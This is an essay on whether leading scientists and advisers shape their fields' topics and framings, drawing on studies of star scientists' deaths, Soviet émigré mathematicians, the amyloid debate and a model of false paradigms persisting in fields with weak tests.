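Advisers who change universities provide something closer to a natural experiment. Angrist and Diederichs followed 367 busy advisers who moved. Within about four years, these advisers had almost no students left at the old university. Among all economics doctoral students, whoever advised them, the number of theses citing the advisers' work fell at the old university and rose at the new one. This suggests that an adviser's presence affects what students read and build on. However, some students may have come to the new university because they already liked the adviser's work, and others may cite a local professor out of courtesy. In a similar comparison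 of 385 advisers, the arrival of a leading adviser had little effect on the average number of articles that graduates published.

In their earlier version, Ding and colleagues compared students of the same adviser. Such students share the adviser's fame, field and funding, so these cannot explain why those who stay closer do better. But the students may still differ in other ways. For example, an adviser might give the central project to the most promising student, who would then both stay close and succeed. Liénard and colleagues checked whether scientists succeeded because they had moved to a more prolific postdoctoral adviser or into a busier subfield, and found no sign of either. They did not test whether the best advisers pick the best applicants.

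The expulsion of professors from German universities in the 1930s is stronger evidence that advisers matter, because students had no say in it, but it concerns how well students did rather than what they worked on. The deaths of star scientists bear more directly on topics. After a star died, collaborators' output in the star's subfield fell by a fifth, which is evidence against students routinely carrying on a star's work. However, only some of the collaborators were former students, and those who kept publishing in the subfield may have stayed on exactly the star's topics.

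A better test would follow students whose adviser died or moved away partway through their training and whose department assigned them a new one. If their later work shifted towards the new adviser's topics, and the work of similar students who kept their adviser did not, the students' choice of adviser could hardly explain the shift. None of the studies described here does this.

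## Why outsiders stay away while a leader is active

If students tend to carry on with their advisers' questions, a field depends partly on outsiders for different ones. In the life sciences, outsiders publish more in a subfield once its star has died, so something about the star's presence probably keeps some of them away. There are four main explanations, each with its own prediction:

- The leader may turn outsiders away directly, by rejecting their grant applications and papers. Entry should then rise mainly after the deaths of leaders who sat on grant panels or edited journals.
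- The leader's reputation may be enough to put people off. Entry should then rise most after the deaths of the most eminent leaders, whatever posts they held.
- The leader's collaborators may control the subfield's grants and journals. Entry should then stay low after the death wherever those collaborators remain in place.
- Outsiders may choose to work where a new idea will meet the least resistance. They should then avoid any crowded or settled subfield, even one without a famous leader, and should react when competitors arrive as well as when a leader dies.

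These explanations overlap, since a famous rival is one of the things a sensible outsider would take into account.

### Panels, journals and formal gates

Few stars held positions that would have let them block outsiders' grants or papers directly. Azoulay and colleagues report that in the five years before the stars died, 3 of the 452 sat on an NIH panel that judges grant applications, and another 3 edited a journal. Excluding these six hardly changed the results.

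The counts of panel members and editors may be too low. *Superstar Extinction* found about five panel members among only 112 stars from much the same population, so the two studies probably counted differently. At that rate, about 20 of the 452 stars would have served on panels. When the researchers checked 50 stars who had never written an editorial, they found that one had edited a journal, which would suggest about nine missed editors in the full sample. But even 30 gatekeepers would be only 7% of the stars. For their deaths alone to produce an average increase of 8.6%, non-collaborators' output in their subfields would have had to more than double.

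A more serious gap is that the study has no data on who peer-reviewed which papers. Journals ask leading scientists to judge papers anonymously, so a star with no official post could still have recommended rejecting many outsiders' papers.

Formal entry rules do keep people out where they exist. After a surge of low-quality submissions, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, tightened its rules for new authors, first in mathematics in December 2025 and then in every subject in January 2026. In most subjects, an institutional email address had been enough. Newcomers now also needed an earlier paper in the same section, or else a personal endorsement from an established author. In *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, Wang (2026) estimates that the number of new authors fell by about 13%. A comparison with a biology server that had not changed its rules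 suggests that many of those kept out posted elsewhere and carried on with their research.

A leader can have a similar effect without any rule. "A superstar scientist doesn't have to exert power themselves in order to be powerful," the physicist Aaron Clauset told Undark. He argues that many people in a field have a stake in the star's ideas because those ideas have helped advance their own research. While the star is alive, attention stays on those ideas, and other ideas are unlikely to be accepted easily.

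Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, says that scientists usually have more ideas than time, so they may ask whether an idea is so controversial that it will take a lot of energy "to get traction". An outsider who decides that it will can drop the idea without ever submitting a paper or an application. Undark also describes a 2016 American study of why older scientists received so much more grant money than younger ones. It found that younger scientists applied less often, which a funder would have missed if it had examined only its rejections.

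### The star's eminence

To test whether a star's reputation deters outsiders, Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields at the median of each of four measures of the star's eminence and estimated the increase among non-collaborators separately in each half. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets and asterisks as in the earlier tables. A coefficient of 0.162, for example, means a rise of 17.6%.

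| Measure of eminence | Lower half | Upper half | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star's papers | 0.059 (0.037) | 0.116* (0.050) | 0.9 |
| Star's citations | 0.036 (0.042) | 0.125* (0.040) | 1.5 |
| Star's NIH funding | 0.014 (0.040) | 0.162* (0.052) | 2.3 |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 0.063* (0.031) | 0.123* (0.045) | 1.1 |

The last column, which is not in the original, shows how far apart the two halves are. It treats them as independent, which is only approximately true. For funding, the calculation is

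(0.162 − 0.014) / √(0.052² + 0.040²) = 2.3

A gap of less than about 2 could easily be due to chance.

The increase is larger for the more eminent stars on every measure, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that such a scholar's presence alone is enough to dissuade outsiders. But the difference is clear only for funding, where it could also arise because a star with large grants leaves more money for other people to win. The star's established rivals did not publish more after the death, which counts against that explanation.

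After the most decorated scientists died, the increase in work by outsiders was small and possibly zero. This is evidence against the idea that outsiders stay away because they are afraid to challenge a famous scientist, since that fear should make the increase largest after these deaths.

Prizes allow a cleaner test because they raise a scientist's reputation without changing the papers already written. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) studied appointments by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American funder. Citations to the winners' earlier papers rose only slightly and briefly. The rise was larger for papers of uncertain quality and for winners who had been less well known.

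The effect on others working on related topics may matter more to outsiders. *Status Spillovers* reports that papers closely related to the work of scientists who won the same appointment went on to lose a substantial share of their citations. If working on topics close to a celebrated scientist's means getting less attention, outsiders have a practical reason to go elsewhere, even if the scientist would welcome them. Reputation would then deter people by lowering what they can expect to gain, which is hard to distinguish from the fourth explanation.

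### The people who remain

A star's collaborators remain after the star dies, and they could keep the subfield closed. To examine this, Azoulay and colleagues looked only at the more highly cited stars, whose deaths had brought in most of the outsiders, and divided their subfields in six further ways.

The first three measure how coherent a subfield is. One is how similar its papers are to the star's own, judged by the 25th closest paper. Another is the share of its papers' references that cite other papers in the subfield. The third, cliquishness, is how often two scientists who have each written with the same person have also written with each other. The other three measure the collaborators' influence. Because the researchers lacked records on journal editors, they counted the editorials and comments that collaborators had written.

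| Feature of the subfield | Lower half | Upper half | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of its papers | 0.202* (0.038) | 0.067 (0.048) | 2.2 |
| References within the subfield | 0.161* (0.053) | 0.096* (0.041) | 1.0 |
| Cliquishness | 0.129* (0.049) | 0.064 (0.052) | 0.9 |
| Collaborators' editorials | 0.147* (0.056) | 0.086 (0.048) | 0.8 |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | 0.134* (0.043) | −0.078 (0.095) | 2.0 |
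| Collaborators' share of NIH funding | 0.174* (0.051) | 0.084 (0.051) | 1.2 |

The increase is smaller in the upper half in every comparison. The comparison for NIH panels most directly supports control by the star's circle. Where more of the star's collaborators had recently sat on panels, non-collaborators published about 7.5% less than expected after the death, whereas elsewhere they published 14% more. However, the first figure ranges from −24% to +12% and rests on only 1,552 of the 16,890 subfields, presumably because most stars had no collaborators on panels.

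Collaborators may limit entry without meaning to. Azoulay told MIT News, in *New science blooms after star researchers die, study finds*, that outsiders find it harder to have an impact where a tightly connected group influences journals and grants. A group that holds most of a subfield's funding may discourage newcomers because little is left.

Collaborators also work to keep a star's ideas in circulation. In *Death of the salesman but not the sales force*, Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan (2019) compared citations to dead scientists' papers with citations to equivalent papers by living ones. The dead scientists' papers gained citations relative to the others, apparently in large part because their associates promoted them more. The researchers see this as a sign that science judges work inefficiently, since nobody can read everything and interested parties influence what gets noticed.

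This is good evidence that a circle can act on behalf of a leader who has died, but promoting old work does not necessarily exclude new work. The promotion may even have prompted some of the additional papers in which non-collaborators cite the star.

A close-knit field may also be hard for strangers to enter but easy for insiders' students. arXiv's new endorsement rule hardly affected physics, where researchers have many co-authors. In fields with few co-authors, such as economics and quantitative biology, nearly half of the expected newcomers did not appear. Wang suggests that newcomers in the well-connected fields could easily find someone to endorse them, probably in their own laboratory. The outsiders who entered the subfields of star scientists who had died mostly had careers elsewhere and would have lacked such contacts. The two studies also measure connections differently. Wang uses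 the average number of co-authors, which exceeds 930 in one area of experimental physics because papers there can have hundreds of authors.

### How much the comparisons can bear

Azoulay and colleagues describe these results as conditional correlations, not causal effects, because eminence, cliquishness and panel seats were not randomly assigned, though the deaths may have been close to random. For example, research on a rare disease might require access to a few hospitals. The people with access would often work together, and outsiders would find the subject hard to enter without it. Such a subfield would be tightly knit and see little entry after its star's death, even if the clique kept nobody out.

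The features also tend to occur together. A highly cited star usually has larger grants and better-placed collaborators than a less cited one, so the comparisons cannot show which feature matters.

Many of the differences could also be due to chance. For example, the increase in cliquishness is statistically significant in the lower half and not in the upper half, but the two estimates are only 0.9 standard errors apart, so the data are compatible with no difference between them. Only three of the ten gaps in the two tables reach 2 standard errors. One of these is the gap for similarity of papers, and the researchers report that none of the differences in coherence is significant.

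Still, if none of the features mattered, we would expect a gap that large in about one in twenty comparisons, and we would expect the gaps to vary in direction. All ten are in the direction the researchers' account predicts. This consistency is the best evidence in the tables, but it is weaker than it looks because the measures overlap.

### What happens when competitors arrive

If outsiders choose subfields by weighing advantages and disadvantages, they should also avoid one that suddenly becomes crowded. The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a test. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, left after 1992, and about a third of them settled in the United States. Soviet mathematicians had had little contact with the West for decades, and they specialized in different subjects from the Americans. Differential equations, for instance, accounted for 18% of Soviet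 papers but only 5% of American ones.

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, followed American mathematicians before and after the influx of Soviet mathematicians. They classed the ten most popular fields in the Soviet Union, out of 73, as Soviet-style, and grouped the Americans by the field of their first paper. Those who had started in a Soviet-style field had a 30% to 35% chance of writing each later paper in some other field before the influx, and about 50% by 2005. Those who had started elsewhere did not move towards Soviet-style fields. After adjusting for experience and fixed differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran found that the first group's probability of leaving rose by about 12 percentage points relative to the second group.

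New colleagues could have made these fields more attractive by bringing ideas, or less attractive by competing for jobs and attention. To infer which effect was stronger, Borjas and Doran use a simple model. Let S be a mathematician's productivity in a Soviet-style field and A the same person's productivity elsewhere. The influx changes S by g, and moving costs C. The mathematician leaves if

S + g < A − C

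Anyone who had chosen a Soviet-style field presumably had S greater than A, so they would leave only if g were negative and larger in size than C. For example, with S = 10, A = 9 and C = 2, a mathematician would leave only if the influx reduced productivity by more than 3. For the many who did leave, the competition must have far outweighed the benefit of new ideas.

Mathematicians who changed fields took longer to publish in the new one after the influx. The average wait before a first paper outside the Soviet-style fields rose from 2.3 years to 5.1, while the wait for those moving into these fields rose from 2.2 years to 3.4. People who moved may have needed time to learn new methods, or they may already have been struggling to publish.

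The most prolific mathematicians tended to stay. The influx had almost no effect on the movement of the top 1% or so, who published about 3.5 or more papers a year. Borjas and Doran think this group gained most from the émigrés' ideas.

The influx explains only part of the 12-point shift. Mathematicians in the rest of the world also left Soviet-style fields, by about 9 points, although the émigrés increased the supply of mathematicians there by only 2.0%, weighted by output, compared with 3.4% in the United States. Americans moved 3.1 points more with a supply increase 1.4 points larger, so each additional 1% of supply seems to have raised movement by about 2.2 points (3.1/1.4). On that basis, Borjas and Doran attribute about 7.5 points of the American shift to the influx (2.2 × 3.4). This assumes that any other change in the appeal of these fields was the same everywhere.

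New mathematicians were more like outsiders, because they were deciding which field to enter. Before 1992, 32% of Americans' first papers were in Soviet-style fields, compared with 25% afterwards. The share fell by 5.5 percentage points more in the United States than in the rest of the world.

The émigrés could hardly have controlled American journals or hiring when they arrived, so gatekeeping by a leader or a leader's circle is unlikely to explain this avoidance. Awe of great names does not convincingly explain it either. *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream (2026)*, a study of Soviet émigré scientists, describes most of them as capable but not stars, and some worked under more successful compatriots. The influx was therefore a test of what happens when many good competitors, rather than stars, arrive.

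Competition for a limited number of places explains the pattern better. In the 1991–92 academic year, citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired mathematics faculty in the United States. Borjas and Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) that Americans already in the profession produced less, that the émigrés' work made up the difference, and that total output did not clearly grow.

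The émigré chemists whom Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied had the opposite effect, attracting new American inventors to their fields. Universities have a limited number of mathematics posts, whereas a useful line of chemistry can create jobs in industry. Borjas and Doran expect that the same influx might have had very different effects in a competitive labour market. Outsiders may therefore avoid a strong group only where they have to compete with it for a fixed number of places.

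These results support the view that scientists weigh costs and benefits when they choose a subject, but they don't show that new ideas met resistance. An American mathematician could have left differential equations because there were too many applicants for each job, even if everyone in the field would have welcomed a new approach.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing data are on failed grant applications and rejected papers. As a made-up example, suppose outsiders win two grants a year in a subfield while its star is alive and four a year after the star dies. If they applied for 20 a year throughout, reviewers must have become more willing to fund them, which would point to gatekeeping by the star or the star's circle. If their applications rose from 10 to 20 a year and one in five succeeded throughout, the outsiders had been holding back.

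Even these records could mislead, because people who expect to be rejected do not apply. Strict gatekeeping could therefore produce few applications but an ordinary success rate. Researchers could get around this by studying what happens when the star or a collaborator leaves a grant panel at the end of a fixed term. The star is still alive and just as famous, and the date does not depend on the state of the subfield. If outsiders enter when the star's own term ends, the star was probably keeping them out directly, whereas if they enter when collaborators' terms end, the star's circle probably was.

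To test whether reputation keeps outsiders away, researchers could study prizes again, but count the outsiders who enter the winner's subfield instead of the citations to existing papers. The prizes would need to bring little money, since a large sum would also make the winner a stronger competitor.

It will be harder to tell whether outsiders stay away because of a star's reputation or because they expect their ideas to be received badly. One test would compare equally famous stars who differ in helpfulness, as Oettl measured it. If outsiders avoid helpful and unhelpful stars equally, fame itself probably deters them, but if they avoid only the unhelpful ones, they probably expect a bad reception.

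Researchers could also interview the newcomers. Azoulay and colleagues did not contact any of them, so nobody knows whether they had heard about the death. Those who had never heard of the star could not have been waiting for the star to die, and a change among editors and reviewers would better explain their arrival.

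## Whether new topics and sources amount to a new framing

When outsiders stay away from a star's subfield, for whatever reason, the harm depends on what they would have contributed. If they would have brought only new methods and sources, the work goes more slowly, but if they would have questioned its assumptions, the people who remain may keep working on a badly posed problem. Azoulay and colleagues measured words, references and keywords but not assumptions, so their results are evidence about framing only to the extent that those measures reflect it.

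### What each measure would catch

Text similarity detects changes of topic well, but it can miss a change of framing, because two papers that disagree about what causes a disease can use nearly the same words. The study of star scientists' deaths counts a paper as part of a subfield only if its wording resembles that of the star's work, so it might miss outsiders who described the problem in entirely new terms. Their arrival would then look like a decline in the subfield.

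The share of references from inside the subfield shows where authors look for ideas. Newcomers with a new framing would probably cite other fields, but so would newcomers who had only borrowed a technique. Some new framings also come from a field's own standard works. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) points out that all seven references in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation were to mainstream mathematics and logic. Turing laid the foundation for computer science by approaching a known problem in logic through machines and procedures instead of axioms and theorems.

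A new pair of keywords shows that someone has connected two subjects, but not how. "Inflammation" and "cell death" form the same pair whether the author thinks that inflammation kills cells or that dying cells cause inflammation. PubMed's indexers also choose keywords from an official list, and new concepts take time to appear on it.

The disruption index comes closest to measuring whether one idea has displaced another, but it covers only the works that a paper cites. Li and colleagues show that the score depends mainly on the most cited of those works. They approximate it as

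D ≈ d / (1 + b)

Here d is the share of citing papers that cite none of the paper's references, minus the share that cite at least one. The term b is the citation count of the paper's most cited reference, divided by the paper's own citation count. Azoulay and colleagues used d alone.

This is a problem for studying newcomers, because the additional papers published after a star's death cited nothing from the star's subfield. Suppose a newcomer uses a technique from statistics to persuade everyone to drop the star's assumptions. If later authors cite both the newcomer's paper and its statistical source, the paper gets a low score even though everyone has dropped those assumptions.

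### Two invented papers on Alzheimer's disease

All four measures can be misleading at once. In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid forms plaques in the brain. Suppose everyone in a subfield assumes these plaques cause the disease and therefore expects a solution to be a way of removing them.

Suppose a nanoparticle specialist who has never worked on the brain publishes a paper on particles that remove plaques faster than existing drugs. Much of the paper's vocabulary and nearly all its references come from materials science, and its keywords have never appeared together. Of the 40 later papers that cite it, 30 cite none of its references because they only use the particles, so d is (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5.

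Meanwhile, a long-standing member of the subfield publishes a critique, arguing from existing data that plaques are the brain's response to some earlier damage, so removing them might do no good. The critique uses the usual terms and cites the standard works to dispute them. Of the 40 later papers that cite it, 30 also cite those works, because anyone who joins the argument has to discuss both sides. The critique's d is therefore −0.5, almost exactly the median (−0.49) for papers in the star-death study.

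| Measure | Nanoparticle paper | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the subfield's usual wording | Lower | High |
| References from inside the subfield | Almost none | Most |
| Keyword pairs | New | Old |
| Disruption (d) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Framing | Unchanged | Changed |

Turing's paper had conventional references, but its disruption score is 0.71 because most later papers that cited it did not cite the works it drew on. Disruption scores can therefore detect a new framing that the other measures miss, but only after later papers have stopped citing the old works.

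### Extending an idea or displacing it

Li and colleagues examined 41 million papers and found that those citing unusual combinations of journals tended to be less disruptive. They also compared 2,461 papers with later versions of the same papers and found that disruption fell slightly as authors added more unusual references.

They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of innovation. A paper that draws on distant fields usually extends an established idea to a new setting, while a paper that displaces an idea does the same job better and so tends to be on the same topic. James Watson and Francis Crick's model of DNA, for example, displaced a rival model of the same molecule within a year. Among 24,777 highly cited papers with positive disruption scores, those with higher scores were closer in wording to their most cited reference.

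If this is right, the topics of the newcomers' papers aren't evidence against a new framing, since new framings usually displace old ones on similar topics. But the newcomers relied on outside sources, which suggests they were extending ideas from elsewhere.

However, the index may be a poor guide to framing. In a survey by Li and colleagues, 20 researchers named papers they considered disruptive, and these had high scores (0.21 on average), so the index matches some researchers' idea of disruption. But *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, by Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, found no such match when 459 researchers at Norwegian institutions judged their own work. Across 1,214 papers, those the researchers considered groundbreaking had slightly lower disruption scores than their other papers. This second survey did not define "groundbreaking", and researchers may misjudge their own work,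 so it is not a direct test either.

The index also seems to favour methods over theories. When Li and colleagues had a language model classify highly cited papers, methods averaged 0.032 and theories 0.013. Authors often cite a new theory alongside the old one, which lowers the new theory's score. Yet a new theory is more likely to change what people think needs explaining, whereas a new method can leave the problem unchanged, as the nanoparticles do.

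High citation counts are no better as evidence of new framings. Leibel and colleagues cite a study in which Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken classified 335 articles behind the journal *Science*'s annual lists of breakthroughs. Of these, 77% addressed a known question and agreed with existing theory, and only 11% challenged the literature. The sharp rise in highly cited papers after a star's death could therefore consist almost entirely of excellent work within the old framing.

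### Small revolutions

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that newcomers took up a subfield's mainstream questions with newer ideas from other areas, but they do not claim that the newcomers overturned anything. They divided papers into six groups by disruption score and estimated the change in each group after a star's death. Papers by non-collaborators increased most in the middle of the range. They did not increase among the most disruptive 5% or the least disruptive 10%, though these estimates are imprecise. The researchers describe the result as many "small r" revolutions, in which new ideas come forward without necessarily eclipsing the old ones.

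This undercuts the strong claim that leading scientists constrain how their fields think. If the stars had been holding back a different view of the problem, we would expect some of the papers published after their deaths to displace the old view. Azoulay and colleagues were also cautious in a 2015 draft, where they answered the question in the title with "Sort of" in the abstract. But they chose a setting with few new framings to find. In the published article, they write that biomedical research has been "normal" science, meaning work within a settled framework, since molecular biology acquired its unifying theory around 1970.

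A more generous reading is that many small shifts can add up to a new framing. Duede and Evans (2021) give a reason to expect this in *The Social Abduction of Science*. They argue that insiders are best at noticing results that violate their field's expectations, but outsiders are more likely to know the ideas that could explain them. Röntgen, for example, discovered X-rays in 1895 with standard equipment for producing cathode rays. Because he knew that magnets deflect cathode rays, he realized that something else was lighting up his screen. But he had no theory from another field to explain the new rays, so he called them "X".

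On this account, a new framing usually comes from insiders and outsiders talking to each other. The additional papers after a star's death show little sign of this, since they cite nothing from the subfield, although such papers were already common before the death. Small shifts also add up to a new framing only if they push in the same direction. For example, if ten newcomers each brought a better way of removing plaques, the subfield would become more committed to removing them. The star-death study is good evidence that newcomers brought new sources to old questions, but it cannot show whether anyone's assumptions changed.

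### Political viewpoints in economics

Economists who study the same question often differ politically, so researchers can compare their articles to look for differences of viewpoint within a topic. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) started with economists whose political behaviour they could observe and identified phrases in academic articles that predicted it. They checked the predictions on economists they had not used to develop them, then estimated the political leanings of the rest of the profession. They detected partisanship even among economists estimating the same quantity, whose work would look alike if classified only by topic.

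These leanings also correlated with the economists' results, including their estimates of how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to tax rates. According to Columbia Business School, moving from the most left-wing economist's estimate to the most right-wing one lowers the optimal tax rate from 77% to 60%.

But a political leaning differs from a framing. Economists who produce these estimates can disagree about the size of the response but agree that it should determine the tax rate. Someone who thought the rate should depend on how much political power great wealth brings would be framing the problem differently. The study shows that software can detect political leanings within a topic, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure framings, but it did not measure framings itself.

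The results also do not show that students take on their advisers' politics. In a 2014 draft, Jelveh and colleagues reported that economists sort substantially by ideology into fields, departments and methodologies, but found no evidence that editors' ideology decided what journals published. In an article for Columbia Business School, they suggest that liberal economists may choose to study labour markets because they know others in the field share their beliefs. With such sorting, students and advisers would often agree even if neither had influenced the other. To separate influence from sorting, researchers would need to know what views students held before they met their advisers.

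### The dispute over amyloid

Critics say that leaders in Alzheimer's research did protect a framing. Since the 1980s, much of the research has centred on two proteins, amyloid and tau, according to Harvard Medicine Magazine's *The Puzzle of Alzheimer's Disease*. The amyloid hypothesis holds that the build-up of amyloid causes the disease. Some scientists with rival theories have complained that its leading supporters used their influence over grants and journals to keep other approaches out. Their accounts are evidence that some people met resistance, but not of how much work the field lost, because reviewers in any competitive field reject most proposals.

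Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that researchers had good reasons to concentrate on amyloid. Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, gives several reasons, including that mutations that cause inherited Alzheimer's implicate amyloid. In 2001, for example, Lars Lannfelt and colleagues described a Swedish family with early Alzheimer's and a mutation that makes amyloid more likely to clump. Amyloid was also an attractive drug target, and brain scans eventually let researchers watch it accumulate and disappear.

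Many of the largest drug companies also invested heavily in amyloid. They were spending their own money and would have profited from a better idea, so academic gatekeeping is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still be a partial explanation, because companies rely on academic research for targets.

Yassine asks whether researchers were too quick to assume, from the mutations behind inherited Alzheimer's, that removing amyloid would treat the much more common late-onset form. Thousands of papers could rely on that assumption and still have the same keywords and references as papers that don't.

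Both sides can cite the drug trials. Antibodies that clear amyloid failed for years, but American regulators have since approved some, including lecanemab and donanemab. Cassella (2026), in *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why*, reports that new drugs modestly slow decline in early Alzheimer's. Yassine calls the benefits limited. Simons (2026), in *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer’s Drugs Are a Bust*, describes a new study that casts doubt on whether reducing amyloid can meaningfully change the long-term course of the disease. However, Simons writes for a website that campaigns against much of psychiatric drug treatment.

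A modest benefit suggests that amyloid contributes to the disease, so the hypothesis was probably at least partly right. But this doesn't settle the dispute about leadership. Leaders can exclude better ideas while defending one that is partly right, and a field can agree on a mistaken idea because the evidence at the time favoured it.

The field's recent interest in tau shows how a topic can change while much of the framing stays the same. Breindl (2026), in *AAIC 2026*, reports that Ryan Watts, head of the drug company Denali Therapeutics, told a major dementia conference that new clinical data might validate tau as a second target after amyloid. The aim is still to find a harmful protein and reduce its level, though a keyword count would record tau as a new direction.

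Experts are arguing more openly about the definition of Alzheimer's disease. Schwitzer (2026), in *"The Alzheimer's wars" over a controversial new definition for the disease*, summarizes a *New Yorker* article on a definition that would include people who have no symptoms but whose tests or scans show plaques or tangles. Some experts fear that this would burden many people who may never develop dementia. It would also change what counts as treating the disease, since a drug could count as a treatment if it cleared plaques in someone who would never have lost their memory.

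### Reading papers for their assumptions

Researchers could measure framing directly by coding the assumptions in papers published before and after a leader's exit. They could use matched comparisons, as the star-death study does, but would need to select papers differently. For example, they could include every paper on a disease, whatever its wording, so that they don't miss papers that describe the problem in new terms.

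People who know the field, including its critics, would first list its assumptions. One might be that removing amyloid helps patients with late-onset Alzheimer's. Two coders would then read each paper without knowing its authors, its date or whether a leader had died. They would record whether the paper relies on each assumption, disputes it or does not need it. Authors seldom state what everyone around them believes, so the coders should also ask whether the paper's conclusion would still hold if the assumption were false.

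Coders may agree often simply because one answer is so common. Suppose each of them judges that 80% of papers rely on the assumption, and they agree on 85% of papers. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

This is only moderate agreement, so the coders would need clearer questions before going on.

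Suppose that, with better questions, they found the share of papers relying on the assumption fell from 90% to 70% where the leader had died, and from 90% to 85% where the leader had lived. The estimated effect of the death would be a fall of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, they would need about 180 papers in each of the four groups, or 720 in all. They would need more if papers from the same subfield tended to share assumptions, which is likely.

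A language model trained on the coders' answers could classify many more papers, much as Jelveh and colleagues extended their predictions to the rest of the economics profession. The model might sort papers by topic rather than by their assumptions, so the researchers should test it on papers that share a topic but differ in framing.

They could also compare each author's papers before and after the leader's death. If established scientists dropped the assumption afterward, the leader may have been discouraging them from questioning it. If they kept it and only newcomers worked without it, the framing would have changed because different people were publishing, much as Planck described.

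## Whether strong leadership helps or harms a field that cannot test its ideas

A leader who keeps a field within one framing may help it if the framing is right and harm it if the framing is wrong. If experiments can test the framing, the field will probably find out whether it is right, though perhaps late. A field that can't test its ideas, as may be the case with alignment theory, lacks this safeguard. Arguments about such fields therefore rely mostly on mathematical models of scientific communities, with some evidence from closed communities in biomedicine.

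### What constraint can do for a field

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought that shared assumptions made science productive. He called these assumptions, together with the achievements that inspired them, a paradigm. According to Kindi's *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*, he saw dogmatic commitment to established norms as an unexpected source of scientific success. Researchers who take a paradigm for granted can assume that their problems have solutions and work on the details. Chemists who accept that atoms exist, for example, can spend their time measuring atomic weights instead of defending the existence of atoms in every paper.

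*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) adds that scientists couldn't judge one another's work without some agreement on which problems matter and what counts as good evidence. They also need to trust colleagues whose work they can't check, and trust comes more easily between people with similar training and methods.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that limits on entry may help a young field. The prospect of directing a new field may also encourage scientists to take early risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe project is worth 10 to a scientist's career, while a risky one has a one-in-ten chance of founding a new subfield and is worth nothing if it fails. The risk is worth taking only if founding the subfield is worth more than 100. It might be worth 60 if rivals can move in at once and 120 if the founder can direct the work for a decade. Patents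 rest on the same reasoning and have the same drawback, since they reward the founder by restricting everyone else.

These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them. Kuhn's argument also depends on tests. As Duede and Evans note, Kuhn thought that uniformity prepares a field to recognize and resolve a crisis. In a field without tests, few results can violate anyone's expectations, so decades of work could build on a mistake.

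### How a false paradigm can survive

The economist Milton Friedman argued that weak evidence slows the removal of false theories but does not prevent it. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) presents a model in which Friedman is right if scientists are fair, but can be wrong if they slightly favour their own side.

In the model, two paradigms compete, and nobody knows which describes the world better. All senior scientists train students at the same rate. Each student adopts their adviser's paradigm and keeps it for life. A randomly chosen senior scientist decides whether each student gets tenure, and students who don't get it leave the field.

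Suppose first that the evaluators are fair. They reject candidates from the better paradigm with probability a and candidates from the worse one with probability p. Because the better paradigm tends to produce better research, p is larger than a. Akerlof and Michaillat call p the field's power, after the statistical term for a test's chance of rejecting a false hypothesis.

Now add a bias, e. An evaluator multiplies the chance of rejecting a better-paradigm candidate by 1 − e if they share the paradigm and by 1 + e if they don't. For worse-paradigm candidates, the evaluator multiplies the chance of granting tenure by 1 + e if they share the paradigm and by 1 − e if they don't. The better paradigm is then certain to win only if

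p ≥ a + e / (1 + e)

If power is lower than this, the outcome depends on how many senior scientists hold the better paradigm at the start. It wins if their share is above a threshold s* and dies out if their share is below it:

s* = ½ × [1 − (p − a) / (e × (1 − p + a))]

For example, if a is 0.4 and e is 0.25, the better paradigm is certain to win when power is at least 0.4 + 0.25/1.25 = 0.6. The table gives each candidate's chance of tenure in a field with strong tests (p = 0.7) and in one with weak tests (p = 0.5).

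| Senior scientists who hold the better paradigm | Better-paradigm candidates | Worse-paradigm candidates, strong tests | Worse-paradigm candidates, weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% | 40% |

When tests are strong, candidates from the better paradigm always do better than their rivals. When tests are weak, they do worse if fewer than about 28% of senior scientists share their views. At 10%, for example, the better paradigm's share shrinks further and the false paradigm takes over.

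In the middle row the two sides' biases cancel out, so the figures are the same as if every evaluator were fair. The better paradigm would then take three times as long to spread with the weak tests as with the strong ones, but it would still win, as Friedman expected.

The bottom row shows that the same bias can help. When 90% of senior scientists hold the better paradigm, its candidates lead by 28 percentage points under weak tests, compared with 10 points in a fair field. Loyalty to a paradigm strengthens whichever one most senior scientists already hold, so strong leadership would help a field whose leaders happened to be right from the start.

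As tests weaken, the threshold rises towards 50%, however small the bias. In a field with almost no tests, the paradigm that starts with a majority wins, whether or not it is true. A leader who trained most of a field's senior members would in effect have chosen the field's paradigm.

Faster retirement doesn't help in this model, because both sides retire at the same rate. Departures matter only if they come mainly from one side. Suppose two of ten senior scientists hold the better paradigm. With the weak tests in the example, three of the other eight would have to leave without being replaced to raise the minority's share above 28%. With almost no tests, seven would have to leave.

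### Missing tests and ignored tests

Akerlof and Michaillat compare their result with experiments on flour beetles at the University of Chicago in the 1950s and 1960s. When researchers put two species in the same jar, one always died out, and sometimes it was the one that did better on its own. This could happen because each species ate the other's eggs more readily than its own.

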